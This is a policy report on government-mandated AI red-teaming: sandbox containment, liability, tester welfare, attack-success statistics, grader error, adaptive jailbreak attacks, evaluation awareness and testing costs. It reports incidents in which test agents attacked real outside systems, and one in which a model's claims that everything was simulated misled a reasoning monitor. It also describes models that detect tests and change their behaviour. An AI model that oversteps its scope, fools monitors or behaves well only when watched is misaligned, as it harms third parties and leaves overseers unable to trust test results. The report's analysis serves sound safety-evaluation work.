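4. State the permitted targets and actions in the prompt, and phrase limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still makes sense if somebody has left a connection open, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false.
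5. Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout, and end the run if it leaves its scope.

ASD's November 2026 guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, adds credentials that expire quickly and emergency shutdowns that staff have practised. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. When Anthropic used its own incidents to test a monitor that reviews a model's reasoning after the fact, the monitor missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated led the monitor to the same conclusion. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably.

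These precautions are sensible, but it is awkward for a developer to set the working conditions of the people who test its models. A regulator could write the containment rules instead and let the tester or a neutral party run the monitor.

Isolation also makes a test less realistic. Real attackers download tools, look up newly published flaws and open accounts on public services. An agent that can't do these things may fail for reasons that would not stop a criminal, so the report may understate the danger. Testers can put copies of common tools inside the sandbox or allow connections to a short list of approved sites. They can also simulate the internet, but the model may detect the simulation. In Järviniemi and colleagues' simulated challenges, GPT-6 Astra described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs.

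UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports live monitoring, a new approach to designing tests and tighter controls on internet access, which staff must now justify each time. Requiring a justification seems the right default, provided the test report lists the steps an agent could not attempt without access. Much other red-teaming is unaffected, because a tester doesn't need internet access to find out whether a chatbot will explain something it should refuse.

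Poor containment also reduces testing capacity. UK AISI stopped its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident and could not resume most of its work until about two months later. If a testing regime depends on a few organisations, an accident at one of them can delay tests of several models.

### Who pays and who has to be told

The incidents have raised questions about liability and disclosure, as The Record noted in August. If an agent in a compulsory test deleted an outside company's customer records, the company might blame the tester who ran the agent, the contractor who built the sandbox, the developer who supplied a model without filters, or the government that ordered the test.

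Making the tester pay for everything would encourage careful containment, but one large claim could bankrupt a small nonprofit, and the field has few testers. If the developer pays, it has a reason to refuse risky tests or insist on controlling them. A third option is to charge whoever controlled the part that failed. UK AISI would then pay for its decision to open the internet connection, and Anthropic's partner for its configuration error. But Anthropic attributes the incidents partly to its models' tendency to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, so even this rule would often split the cost. A mandate should at least require the parties to agree on the split before testing starts.

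The safe-harbour promises that some researchers want from developers would not help if an agent destroyed a third party's data during a test, because those promises don't bind the third party.

A mandate could require testers to carry insurance, so that victims get paid even when the tester has little money. Insurers would need to estimate how often tests cause damage and how large the claims might be, but they have only a few very different incidents to work from. High premiums could keep out university groups and small firms. The developer could add the tester to its own policy, but that would make the tester more dependent on the developer. A shared fund, financed by all the developers under test, would reduce that dependence.

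Incident reporting costs less and would help other testers quickly. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it found the first three intrusions. Without that disclosure, the affected companies might have waited much longer to learn what had happened. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts, and it did not find the fourth incident, which dated from January, until August.

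Early reports can also be wrong. On July 30, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures and said that Claude seemed to have mistaken real targets for part of the simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation as too strong and concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing. A mandate could therefore require two reports, one sent within days to the people affected, the developer and the regulator, and another after a proper investigation, preferably with an outsider involved. Anthropic has given METR at least eight weeks to investigate its four incidents, with access to transcripts and staff, and Järviniemi and colleagues say that METR will also review the British incident.

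### The strain on testers

Testing can also harm the testers, who may spend whole days reading descriptions of violence or abuse and have to keep thinking of ways to make the next answer worse. Majumdar and colleagues cite a finding by OpenAI staff that both the content and this adversarial thinking can cause psychological harm and reduce productivity.

The strain can also affect the findings. An exhausted tester may abandon a promising attack or stop noticing shocking answers, and the report will make the model look safer than it is. Content moderators have faced similar work for years, and some of the same measures could help testers: shorter shifts, rotation between subjects, access to counselling and a right to refuse certain material without losing the job. Automated graders can also sort the answers first, so that people read only the uncertain or serious ones.

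These measures add to the expert hours a test requires, so a testing organisation competing on price may be tempted to leave them out. Freelancers and volunteers are especially at risk because they may have no employer to provide counselling or sick pay. A mandate could require the written plan to cover tester care and the contract to include its cost, so that careful organisations don't lose work to cheaper ones.

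## Making results reproducible and comparable

Suppose a tester reports that an attack got past a model's safeguards in 12 of 200 attempts, an attack success rate of 6%. The developer wants to see the attack work so it can fix the weakness. A second laboratory wants to run the same test and get a rate close to 6%. A regulator has a reported rate of 4% for a competing model and wants to know which model is safer.

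The developer needs only one more success, while the second laboratory has to copy the whole procedure. The regulator needs a procedure that measures the same thing on both models, so its comparison can fail even if each laboratory can reproduce its own figure exactly.

### What gets in the way of a repeat

A language model usually picks each token at random, favouring the more likely ones, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and a dangerous answer on the next. Testers can reduce this variation by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. But this makes the test less realistic if customers use the model at a higher temperature.

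Developers can also change a model, or the filters around it, without changing the product's name. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. When a second laboratory can't repeat an attack, the first may have made a mistake, or the developer may have fixed the weakness. To find out which, the second laboratory has to test the exact version that the first one tested, so the developer has to keep old versions available.

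Testers often withhold the prompts that worked, because criminals could also use a working attack on a popular product. This protects the public but prevents other researchers from reproducing the results.

| Obstacle | Repeating one attack | Getting the same rate | Comparing two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random outputs | A working attack may fail on the next try | Small samples give different rates | A small gap may be chance |
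| Silent updates | The weakness may be gone | The second laboratory tests a different model | The results may describe versions that are no longer on sale |
| Changed filters | A filter may now block the attack | The rate changes although the model does not | One model may have had its filters on and the other off |
| Different graders | Laboratories may disagree on whether the answer was harmful | The rate depends on who or what judges the answers | A grader may make more mistakes on one model |
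| Human skill | It matters little if the prompt is on record | A stronger team finds more | The model with the better attackers looks worse |
| Withheld details | Outsiders cannot try the attack | Outsiders have to invent their own attacks | Readers cannot check that the attacks were equally strong |

### How many attempts a claim needs

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

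1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attack that works 1% of the time will almost certainly fail if a tester tries it once, but it has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of working at least once in 100 attempts. A second laboratory that makes 100 attempts therefore has about a 37% chance of never seeing the attack work, even though the original report was right.

If every attack in a test fails, the result sets an upper limit on the attack success rate. At 95% confidence, that limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so 300 failures still allow a true rate near 1%. At that rate, all 300 attempts would fail about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). Even with a limit of 0.1%, a million attempts by real attackers could produce up to a thousand successes.

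The same uncertainty affects the regulator's comparison. With 12 successes in 200 attempts (6%), the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 3.5% to 10.2%, and with 8 successes (4%), it runs from 2.0% to 7.7%. These ranges overlap so much that the gap could easily be chance. The testers would need roughly 1,900 attempts on each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size.

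These calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that attempts are independent. Real tests often violate both assumptions. If an attack always works on one harmful request in a hundred and never works on the others, its average success rate is 1%. But someone who picks one request at random and repeats it 100 times has only a 1% chance of seeing a success, not the 63% that the assumptions imply. Human attackers also learn from their failures, so their later attempts are more likely to work. And 300 failures with weak attacks put an upper bound only on the success rate of weak attacks.

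### Two percentages that measure different things

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a published "attack success rate" is usually the share of goals that the attacker reached, where a goal is one harmful request. The term is easy to misread as the share of attempts that succeeded. An attacker who gets more tries at each goal will reach more goals, so a study can raise its rate without improving the attack.

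One study compared a new attack with an older one on Llama 2, a model from Meta. The new attack achieved 89% of its goals and the older one 31%. But for each goal, the researchers generated 392 answers with the new attack (eight under each of 49 settings) and had a program pick the most promising, while the older attack got one answer per goal. If each answer has just a 1% chance of success, 392 answers will include at least one success 98% of the time. The new attack may still be better, but these two figures can't show it.

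Chouldechova and colleagues then ran their own version of the experiment, collecting 49 answers to each of 100 harmful requests under every setting. The share of single answers that succeeded stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small chance, and a small chance on each try makes at least one success likely over many tries.

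Repeating a plain request many times can work nearly as well as a sophisticated attack. In one study, researchers sent 160 plain requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a high temperature and with no attack technique. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was graded a success. In an earlier study, the best of 17 published attacks on that model had reached 88%. The two studies used different graders, so the comparison is approximate.

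The choice of requests can also distort a rate. Some of the 160 supposedly harmful requests were innocent, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the ten requests about political activities, answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two would clearly comply with it, and the other seven were borderline. A model gets a worse safety score on such a test if it helpfully answers the innocent requests.

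They conclude that comparing two success rates is meaningful if the rates estimate comparable quantities and the measurements are valid. A regulator can help with the first condition by having every tester use the same requests and the same number of tries per request. It could also ask for the success rate on a single try alongside the rate after, say, 100 tries, because an occasional user and a persistent criminal pose different risks.

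### How grader errors change the result

A large test produces too many answers for people to read, so testers usually have a program judge them. Its mistakes affect the reported rate as follows:

reported rate = (share of successes caught × true rate) + (share of failures wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

If an attack has a true success rate of 2%, and a grader catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 3% of failures, the reported rate is 0.90 × 0.02 + 0.03 × 0.98, or about 4.7%. This is more than double the true rate, and only 38% of the flagged answers are real successes. Failures outnumber successes 49 to 1, so even a low error rate on failures produces many false alarms.

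A tester who knows the grader's error rates can correct the measured success rate by subtracting the false-alarm rate, then dividing by the share of real successes the grader catches minus the false-alarm rate. If the measured rate is 4.74%, and the grader catches 90% of real successes and has a 3% false-alarm rate, the corrected rate is (4.74 − 3) ÷ (90 − 3), or 2%. This assumes that the grader makes mistakes on these answers as often as it did when its accuracy was measured. When successes are rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate can also change the result substantially. If the tester believes the false-alarm rate is 4% when it is really 3%, the corrected rate falls to about 0.9%.

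The grader may also make different mistakes on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two models with the same true attack success rate of 50% and a grader that is right 80% of the time on both. If the grader catches 76% of successful attacks on the first model and wrongly counts 16% of failed ones as successes, the measured rate is 46%. If it catches 90% and wrongly counts 30% on the second, the measured rate is 60%. The second model looks much less safe, although only the grading differs.

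The choice of grader may also have changed which model appeared more vulnerable in one cited study. A grader based on fixed rules gave an attack a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a grader based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly by giving eight graders the same 1,040 answers. The answers came from one attack on two older Llama models, and one of the researchers also labelled them by hand. The graders' success rates for the two models ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. All eight graders rejected 918 answers and accepted ten. They disagreed about the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 answers that the researcher had counted as successes.

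Hand grading gave success rates of 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3, a difference that could easily be chance. One automated grader put Llama 2 at 4.4% and Llama 3 at 1.9%, while another put them at 3.5% and 7.7%. The first had missed many successful requests for fake news and fake reviews. The second had flagged dozens of harmless answers from Llama 3, most of them refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons.

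Even with a single grader, the success rate depended on the pass mark. One grader scored each answer from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 and above as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

Some of these disagreements are about what counts as harm. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Two graders flagged it for violence and two others treated it as parody. The human reader counted fake news as harmful only if it could plausibly have a harmful effect, but counted instructions for weapons or hacking as harmful even if they would not work. Another careful reader could use different criteria, and Wan and colleagues treat their labels as a reference point rather than the truth.

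A regulator therefore has to define harm before it can ask how accurate a grader is. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own.

Large differences are more robust to the choice of grader. All eight graders scored the study's second attack, which altered the models' internals, far above the first, although its lead ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points. An automatic grader can probably distinguish a model with almost no safeguards from one with good safeguards, but it is a poor basis for ranking two models that are a few points apart.

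### Defences that passed fixed tests

Using the same attacks on every model makes results easier to compare, but it can also make a weak defence look strong, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, tested 12 published defences. Some were meant to stop users from getting forbidden answers, and others to stop hidden instructions in a document or message from hijacking a model. The papers that introduced these defences had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

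Those papers had relied on lists of known attacks, or on general attack software not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead used adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence. Typically, a program generates an attack, scores the model's response and uses the score to improve the next attempt. The researchers picked the method most likely to work against each defence and checked the successes by hand, to make sure that the grader had not counted failed attacks as successes.

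The adaptive attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the defences. Against two defences that add markers or repeat the user's instructions, as few as 1% of the fixed attacks succeeded, but more than 95% of the adaptive ones did. The study also included an online competition, in which over 500 participants found 265 successful attacks on one of these two defences and 178 on the other. In that part of the study, people succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none.

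Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers plenty of computing power to find out whether each defence could fail, not how much effort breaking it would take. This is a sensible way to test a claim that a defence is secure. A regulator may also care about the effort required, since a defence that delays an attacker by two weeks will stop many who would have spent only ten minutes. One well-known automated attack sends the target 256,000 queries to construct a single short piece of text, so a test limited to 1,000 queries represents a very different attacker.

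Adaptive tests are harder to compare because the attacks differ from one defence to the next. Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the 12 defences by their results, partly because each had its own set of test tasks. A regulator could compare how two models hold up against similar effort, rather than identical attacks, by giving testers equal hours, queries and access for each. The same team could attack both models, in random order because practice on the first may help with the second. Fixed attacks would still be useful for checking whether an old weakness has returned.

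### What happened when institutes tested the same model

Government institutes have run several joint tests to see whether different teams get the same answer. In the earliest, held in October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams tested the same model, Llama 3.1 405B, on easy public benchmarks. On a set of school maths problems, the Singaporean team measured 89.9% accuracy, the British team 94.8% and the American team 96.4%. The questions had definite answers, so these results should have been easy to reproduce.

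According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the teams traced the gap to two differences by sharing their code and records. Their software extracted final answers from the model's text in different ways, and they had set different limits on the length of its reasoning. After corrections, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%.

The same teams also scored the model at 73.3, 77.5 and 82.7 on a reading test, and this time no team had made a mistake. The American team got the highest score because it had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer improving its instructions. Its figure is more useful to a reader who wants to know the most the model can do, while the others are closer to what a casual user would get.

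The network's next exercise covered two models in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that three runs in English and two in Japanese gave sufficiently consistent results, so the participants based their analysis on a single run per language. Human annotators were less consistent, and some changed their judgment when they saw the same prompt again.

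Agents proved harder to test. In *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), two models tried each of 79 hacking exercises ten times. One model solved 39 of the exercises (49%) on some attempts but not others, and the other did the same with 45 (57%). If each model had tried each exercise only once, luck would have determined whether many were recorded as solved. More attempts reduced the uncertainty in the overall success rate until about the fifth, when it levelled off.

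Some failures were the testers' fault. One exercise gave the model the wrong name for a file it had to open, which caused four of the ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of similar faults in 13% of one model's failed runs and 40% of the other's. The models could have worked around many of these faults, but the success rates may still be too low. Seah and colleagues also found that one model did worse at higher temperatures, but their analysis and recommendations name different models, so anyone using the report to choose settings would have to ask which is correct.

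A separate part of the exercise tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Depending on the language, one automatic grader disagreed with human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks and another on 23% to 41%. The graders were usually more lenient than the annotators, for instance passing an agent that had begun a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. Agents would therefore tend to look safer in a test that relied on these graders alone.

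South Korea and Singapore then tested how three agents handled confidential data in ordinary office and customer-service tasks. Each institute ran 11 scenarios ten times with every model. The institutes agreed on the scenarios and the main test features but built separate test environments. The table below uses figures from the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026).

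| Model | Fully safe runs, Singapore | Fully safe runs, Korea | Safety checks never triggered, Singapore | Safety checks never triggered, Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (larger, closed) | 57% | 35% | 4.5% | 16.4% |
| B (larger, open) | 36% | 14% | 12.1% | 18.3% |
| C (smaller, open) | 14% | 3% | 26.0% | 82.0% |

Both institutes ranked the models in the same order. But someone who had only Korea's result for model A and Singapore's for model B would think the two were equally safe, although A was clearly better in both institutes' tests. The Singapore institute attributes the gap between the two institutes' results to differences in the test set-up and the agents' scaffolding. For instance, the Korean agents contacted a simulated user through a tool, while the Singaporean software alternated turns between the agent and the user. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*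 (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) explains that the institutes kept such differences on purpose, to see whether they would affect the findings.

The columns on untriggered checks show that results can also mislead when an agent fails early. Checking whether an agent left medical details out of an email is meaningful only if the agent sends the email. An agent that fails before then leaks nothing and may look safe. Model C passed similar shares of the applicable safety checks in Singapore (about 64%) and Korea (60%), but these rates are hard to compare because Singapore's comes from 293 checks and Korea's from only 47. The model rarely got far enough in the Korean tests for the rest to apply.

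A regulator could avoid much of this by having one laboratory test all the models it wants to compare. If it needs several laboratories, each could also test a common reference model to show how their results differ. The regulator couldn't correct for the difference by subtracting a fixed amount, because the gap can vary by model. Singapore's share of fully safe runs was 22 percentage points higher than Korea's for models A and B, but about 11 points higher for C.

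### When a model recognises the test

All these methods depend on a model behaving in a test as it would in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, undermines this. A model might behave well because it has detected the test and then behave badly with real users. More attempts would only measure the test behaviour more precisely.

Two models that would each take a harmful action in 10% of real cases can get different test results if both behave perfectly whenever they recognise a test. If one recognises 20% of its tests and the other recognises 90%, their measured rates of harmful action will be 8% and 1%. The second model looks eight times as safe, but it is only better at recognising tests. Nobody knows how closely real models fit this simplified example, so testers can't use it to correct their results.

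Models can also behave worse when they recognize a test. Seah and colleagues describe an agent that agreed to create a fake identity and apply for a US Social Security number, while warning that people should use "such simulations" responsibly. It might have refused if it had believed the application was real. Evaluation awareness can therefore make the measured rate of harmful behavior too low or too high.

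Testers can count only some of these cases. In the English part of that exercise, which had 156 tasks, Seah and colleagues noticed at least two cases with one model and five with the other. They did not count cases in the other languages, and they could judge only from what the models wrote, so they would have missed any case where a model recognised the test without mentioning it.

Testers often reveal to a model that it is being tested. The Singapore institute found that earlier benchmarks contained phone numbers such as 123-45678-9, email addresses at example.com and websites that ran on the test computer. For the joint test with Korea, the teams used more realistic data, hid the telltale addresses and copied the tools that companies connect to their agents. They also had another model play the user, so that the agent could ask questions as it would in real use.

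The Singapore institute reports that this generally made the results more reliable. But the simulated users sometimes invented details or asked for extra actions, which confused the agents and added a new source of random variation. Baek and colleagues still found that some agents behaved as if they were in a simulation. Making a test realistic takes a lot of work, and a single mistake may be enough for a capable model to recognize it as a test.

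Until testers have a better solution, they can at least publish how often a model showed signs of recognising the test, how they looked for those signs, and separate results for runs with and without them. If nearly all runs contain such signs, a low rate of harmful behaviour is weak evidence of how the model will treat real users.

### What to put in a report, and what to keep back

A second team needs the following information to repeat a test or judge whether it can compare the result with another:

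- **Version:** the exact model, the date, the system prompt and the state of the filters.
- **Settings:** the temperature, length limits, tools and scaffolding, along with the code that extracts the answers.
- **Attempts:** the number of goals and of tries at each, the stopping rule, and any runs that the testers excluded or safety checks that never applied.
- **Grader:** the definition of harm, the instructions to the grader, its version and pass mark, and its error rates for each model and type of attack.
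- **Effort:** the testers' skills, hours, number of queries and level of access.
- **Uncertainty:** the range of plausible rates, the assumptions behind it, and any signs of evaluation awareness.

Researchers should document their human annotators too. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) asks them to record how they chose the annotators, along with the annotators' languages, subject knowledge, pay and any conflicts of interest. Researchers should also allow for disagreement between annotators. If two experts disagree about a dangerous answer, a report that shows only the final label hides the uncertainty.

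With this information, the 6% from the opening example might become: "We tried 200 different requests once each, and 12 answers met our definition of harm (95% interval 3.5% to 10.2%). Two specialists spent 80 hours testing the public version of 4 December with filters on, and read every answer." A regulator could see at once that this result doesn't justify ranking the model below one that scored 4%.

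Testers have to plan for such a report before they start. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers often can't correct an unfair comparison afterwards because they didn't keep detailed enough records. The 2024 joint test led the institutes to discuss registering their methods in advance and agreeing on how to report negative results. A tester who has committed to 200 attempts can't quietly stop after a success or continue until one appears. In exploratory work, a tester who changes the plan to follow up a surprising answer can record the change.

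Publishing everything would be dangerous because full transcripts may contain working attacks and the harmful answers they produced. Developers can also train new models on published test questions, and a developer that knows the grader's exact instructions could train its model to satisfy the grader without making it safer. Someone also has to read and redact thousands of pages, probably a specialist who could otherwise be testing the next model.

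Brundage and colleagues recommend publishing a summary or redacted version of the report and giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. They also want reports to state the conditions under which the findings remain valid. A regulator with the full report could ask a second laboratory to confidentially repeat a sample of the attacks. The testers could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the withheld files, a short code that would reveal any later change to them without disclosing their contents.

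Much of the list above does not need this protection. The number of attempts, the hours spent, the grader's error rates and the range of uncertainty give a criminal very little help, so public safety is not a good enough reason for a tester or developer to keep them secret.

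## What testing costs and how much capacity it needs

The cost of a test includes experts, computing, secure facilities, legal work and the developer's staff time. Prices for whole tests are hard to find, partly because, as Brundage and colleagues note, developers usually grant deeper access through custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. But several organisations have published figures for parts of the work.

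### What one test costs

Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for each flaw they report rather than for their hours, give a rough idea of what expert time costs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes one that Anthropic ran with HackerOne, a company that organises such programmes. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get a protected model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 actively took part. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), although the estimate relies partly on self-reported hours and may be too high.

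Anthropic paid out $95,000, or about $20 an hour. Specialists in biological weapons would normally charge far more. The hourly figure is low because people who found nothing earned almost nothing, and it excludes the cost of the staff who built the system and checked 113 reports. Bounty participants also pursue whatever the rules reward, and the best entries here mostly exploited the automatic grader, for instance by rewording a dangerous question until it was nearly harmless, or by producing very long answers that collected points through volume.

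*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar exercise on a later version of these safeguards. Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk flaw, which took 30 hours to discover. At eight hours a day, testing this single set of safeguards would take one person 217 days, roughly a working year.

Computing is cheap for a short chatbot test but can be expensive for agents, which may take hundreds of steps to complete a task. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports the cost of running three leading models once through several software-engineering benchmarks. One run of a relatively cheap benchmark cost several hundred dollars, and one run of a benchmark with longer tasks cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive model. Testers have to pay again each time they try different tools or prompts.

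Repeating tests to measure how reliably agents succeed also multiplies the cost. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a public leaderboard for which testing nine models on nine benchmarks took 21,730 agent runs and cost about $40,000. Running every test eight times would raise this to about $320,000, or $36,000 per model. The choice of scaffolding also affects the cost. On one set of web tasks, an agent that cost $1,577 to test completed 40% of them, while another completed 42% for $171.

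Testers can save money by stopping each run early, but they may then underestimate the model. In UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), agents solved about 8% of the institute's narrow hacking tasks only when they could use at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. With 2.5 million tokens per task, one recent model could reliably handle hacking tasks that would take a skilled person about 40 minutes. With 50 million, it could handle tasks of about four hours. Newer models gained more from the larger budgets, so testers who keep a limit that was adequate for last year's model may miss much of what a newer one can do.

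Suppose a tester runs an agent on 50 tasks, ten times each, with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. If every attempt reaches the limit, the test uses 25 billion tokens. At $15 per million, the April article's price for Claude Opus 4.1 input, that costs $375,000. Lowering the limit to 2.5 million tokens per attempt would cut the cost to $18,750. Actual costs vary widely because output tokens cost more, stored input costs less and many agents finish early. A cheap model might cost less than a hundredth as much per token.

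An ability quickly becomes cheaper to use after it first appears, but the newest abilities often need more computing to bring out, according to *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the nonprofit FAR.AI. Testers of new models mostly face these greater computing needs. The speaker estimated that thorough and timely testing of new capabilities might cost millions of dollars a year.

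Secure facilities include isolated networks, live monitoring and rooms where testers can examine confidential material. Much of the cost of these facilities is fixed, so an organisation that runs twenty tests a year pays less per test than one that runs two. A small tester can avoid this cost by working on the developer's premises, but then the developer controls more of the test.

Lawyers have to settle confidentiality, publication rights and who pays if an agent damages someone else's computer. If five testing organisations each work with ten developers, they may have to negotiate 50 contracts unless they adopt standard terms.

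More testers mean more work for the developer's own staff. If a developer hires separate specialists for four risks, its engineers may have to explain the same system four times.

### What governments have budgeted

UK AISI lists funding of £66 million a year and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. The funding also pays for research, policy advice and grants to other organisations, so dividing it by the number of models tested would overstate the cost of a test. If UK AISI tested 15 models a year, for example, that calculation would give £4.4 million per model.

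In October 2025, Britain's science department planned to cut the institute's funding from £66 million in 2025/26 to £60 million a year until 2029/30, enough to "maintain current operations" (DSIT, 2025). A flat budget buys less each year if wages and computing needs rise, and leaves no room to test more releases. A year later, HM Treasury added £120 million (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026), which would raise the average to £90 million a year if spread over the four years of the original plan.

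The European AI Office has far less to spend on outside help. In spring 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reported that the office's tender for technical assistance was worth €9.08 million, while a July listing on the procurement site licitatia.ro gave €9.33 million. The European Commission's tender notice divides the work into six lots. Five cover different risks, and their contractors write risk scenarios, build private tests, brief officials and carry out red-teaming on demand. The sixth covers software and cloud infrastructure for testing agents.

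FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) that the contract for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks runs for three years. If the other contracts last as long, the tender provides about €3 million a year, or €500,000 per lot. Red-teaming is only one of several tasks this money has to cover. The AI Office also has its own staff, so its total spending on evaluation is higher, but the contracts alone could not pay for frequent, thorough tests of every large model.

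### How many experts a regime needs

Suppose ten developers each make four major releases a year, and each release requires 30 expert-days of testing in each of the EU Code's four risk areas. One expert works 220 days a year. In this illustrative example, the calculation is:

10 developers × 4 releases × 4 risk areas × 30 days = 4,800 expert-days

4,800 ÷ 220 ≈ 22 full-time experts

This number seems manageable for a field with a few hundred specialists, but changing one assumption can make it much larger, as the table shows.

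| Illustrative assumption | Expert-days a year | Full-time experts |
|---|---|---|
| Four major releases per developer, 30 days per risk area | 4,800 | 22 |
| The same, but experts spend 40% of their time on training, research and administration | 4,800 | 36 |
| Twenty updates per developer, 30 days per risk area | 24,000 | 109 |
| Four major releases, 217 days per risk area | 34,720 | 158 |
| Twenty updates, 217 days per risk area | 173,600 | 789 |

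The last two rows assume that every risk area gets as much work as red-teamers put into one set of safeguards in Cunningham and colleagues' study, which is more than most tests would need. Still, the number of experts needed depends as much on how thoroughly a regulator wants each model tested as on how many companies build such models.

The experts also can't all cover for one another. Dividing 22 people evenly among four risk areas leaves five or six in each, and a biologist with spare time can't fill in for a hacking specialist who is ill.

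### When several launches coincide

The yearly average of 22 testers is enough only if work arrives evenly, but developers want tests shortly before a launch, when the model is nearly finished. One release in the example needs 120 expert-days, so testing it in 10 working days takes 12 people. Testing three such models in the same 10 days takes 36. With only 22 people, the three tests would take more than 16 working days.

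This would happen fairly often. The working year contains 22 ten-day periods, so 40 releases average 1.8 per period. If launch dates fell at random, the chance of three or more releases in a given period would be 27%, according to the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counting independent events. The chance of four or more, which would require at least 48 people, would be 11%. Launch dates probably cluster more than this, because competitors watch one another and may try to launch first.

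Such a cluster occurred on September 22, 2026, when Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna launched (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026). Under the assumptions above, testing them would have required 36 testers for the preceding two weeks. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's Astra had come out about three weeks earlier. Testing all five models from these two developers would have taken 600 expert-days, an eighth of the year's total for all ten developers in the example.

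UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff, so on paper it could have found 36. But many of them do research or specialise in other subjects, and the July incident had interrupted its cyber tests. A shortage of testers was not why it missed the September 22 models. However, the White House's request to test first could make a future cluster of models harder to handle, because a backlog in Washington would leave British testers less time.

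A regime could employ 36 experts all year to cover such periods. They would spend about 61% of their time on required tests and could use the rest to develop new attacks or examine older models. A private testing company would have to charge clients for the quieter months, while a government could count the spare time as research. Neither could guarantee enough people to test a fourth model.

Developers could help by reserving test dates several months ahead. But launch dates are commercially sensitive and often change, and a company that delays its model after reserving a slot leaves testers idle. A cancellation fee would discourage this, but it might also encourage companies to submit unfinished versions to keep their place.

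### Who could pay

The simplest arrangement is for each developer to pay for tests of its own models. The testing budget then grows with the number of releases, and the developer has a reason not to order needless tests. Small developers pay a larger share of their revenue, however. If one release costs $500,000 to test, that is 0.1% of a year's revenue for a company with $500 million but 5% for one with $10 million. The thresholds in current laws exempt most small companies, but not necessarily one that trains a single very large model.

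Direct payment also creates a conflict of interest that makes testers reluctant to upset a client. A bug bounty partly reverses this incentive, because participants earn more by finding serious flaws. But the developer still chooses the questions, sets the prizes and decides which reports qualify.

If the state pays, small developers can get the same test as large ones for free, and testers don't need to please companies, but they do depend on politicians. Computer Weekly reported in July 2026 that the British government would move UK AISI into the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which may give its findings more influence but also ties it more closely to the prime minister's priorities. Public budgets also adjust more slowly than developers' release schedules, which can change in a week. The institute got its extra £120 million a year after DSIT had published a plan for flat funding.

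Public bodies may still depend on companies for computing. The Treasury's announcement included up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for a new British biosecurity laboratory. The laboratory will work on detecting biological threats, so the credits are not for testing the donors' models. But if a testing institute relied on similar gifts, a donor could reduce the institute's testing by giving less.

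Under a levy, all developers pay into a common fund, which is used to pay testers. How much a small company pays depends on how the cost is divided. At an invented rate of $2,000 per expert-day, the 4,800 days in the example would cost $9.6 million a year. If ten developers split this equally, each would pay $960,000. If they paid in proportion to revenue, a company with $500 million out of a combined $100 billion would pay $48,000. The large companies might then object that they were paying for their competitors' tests, and the small company would have little reason to limit how many tests it used.

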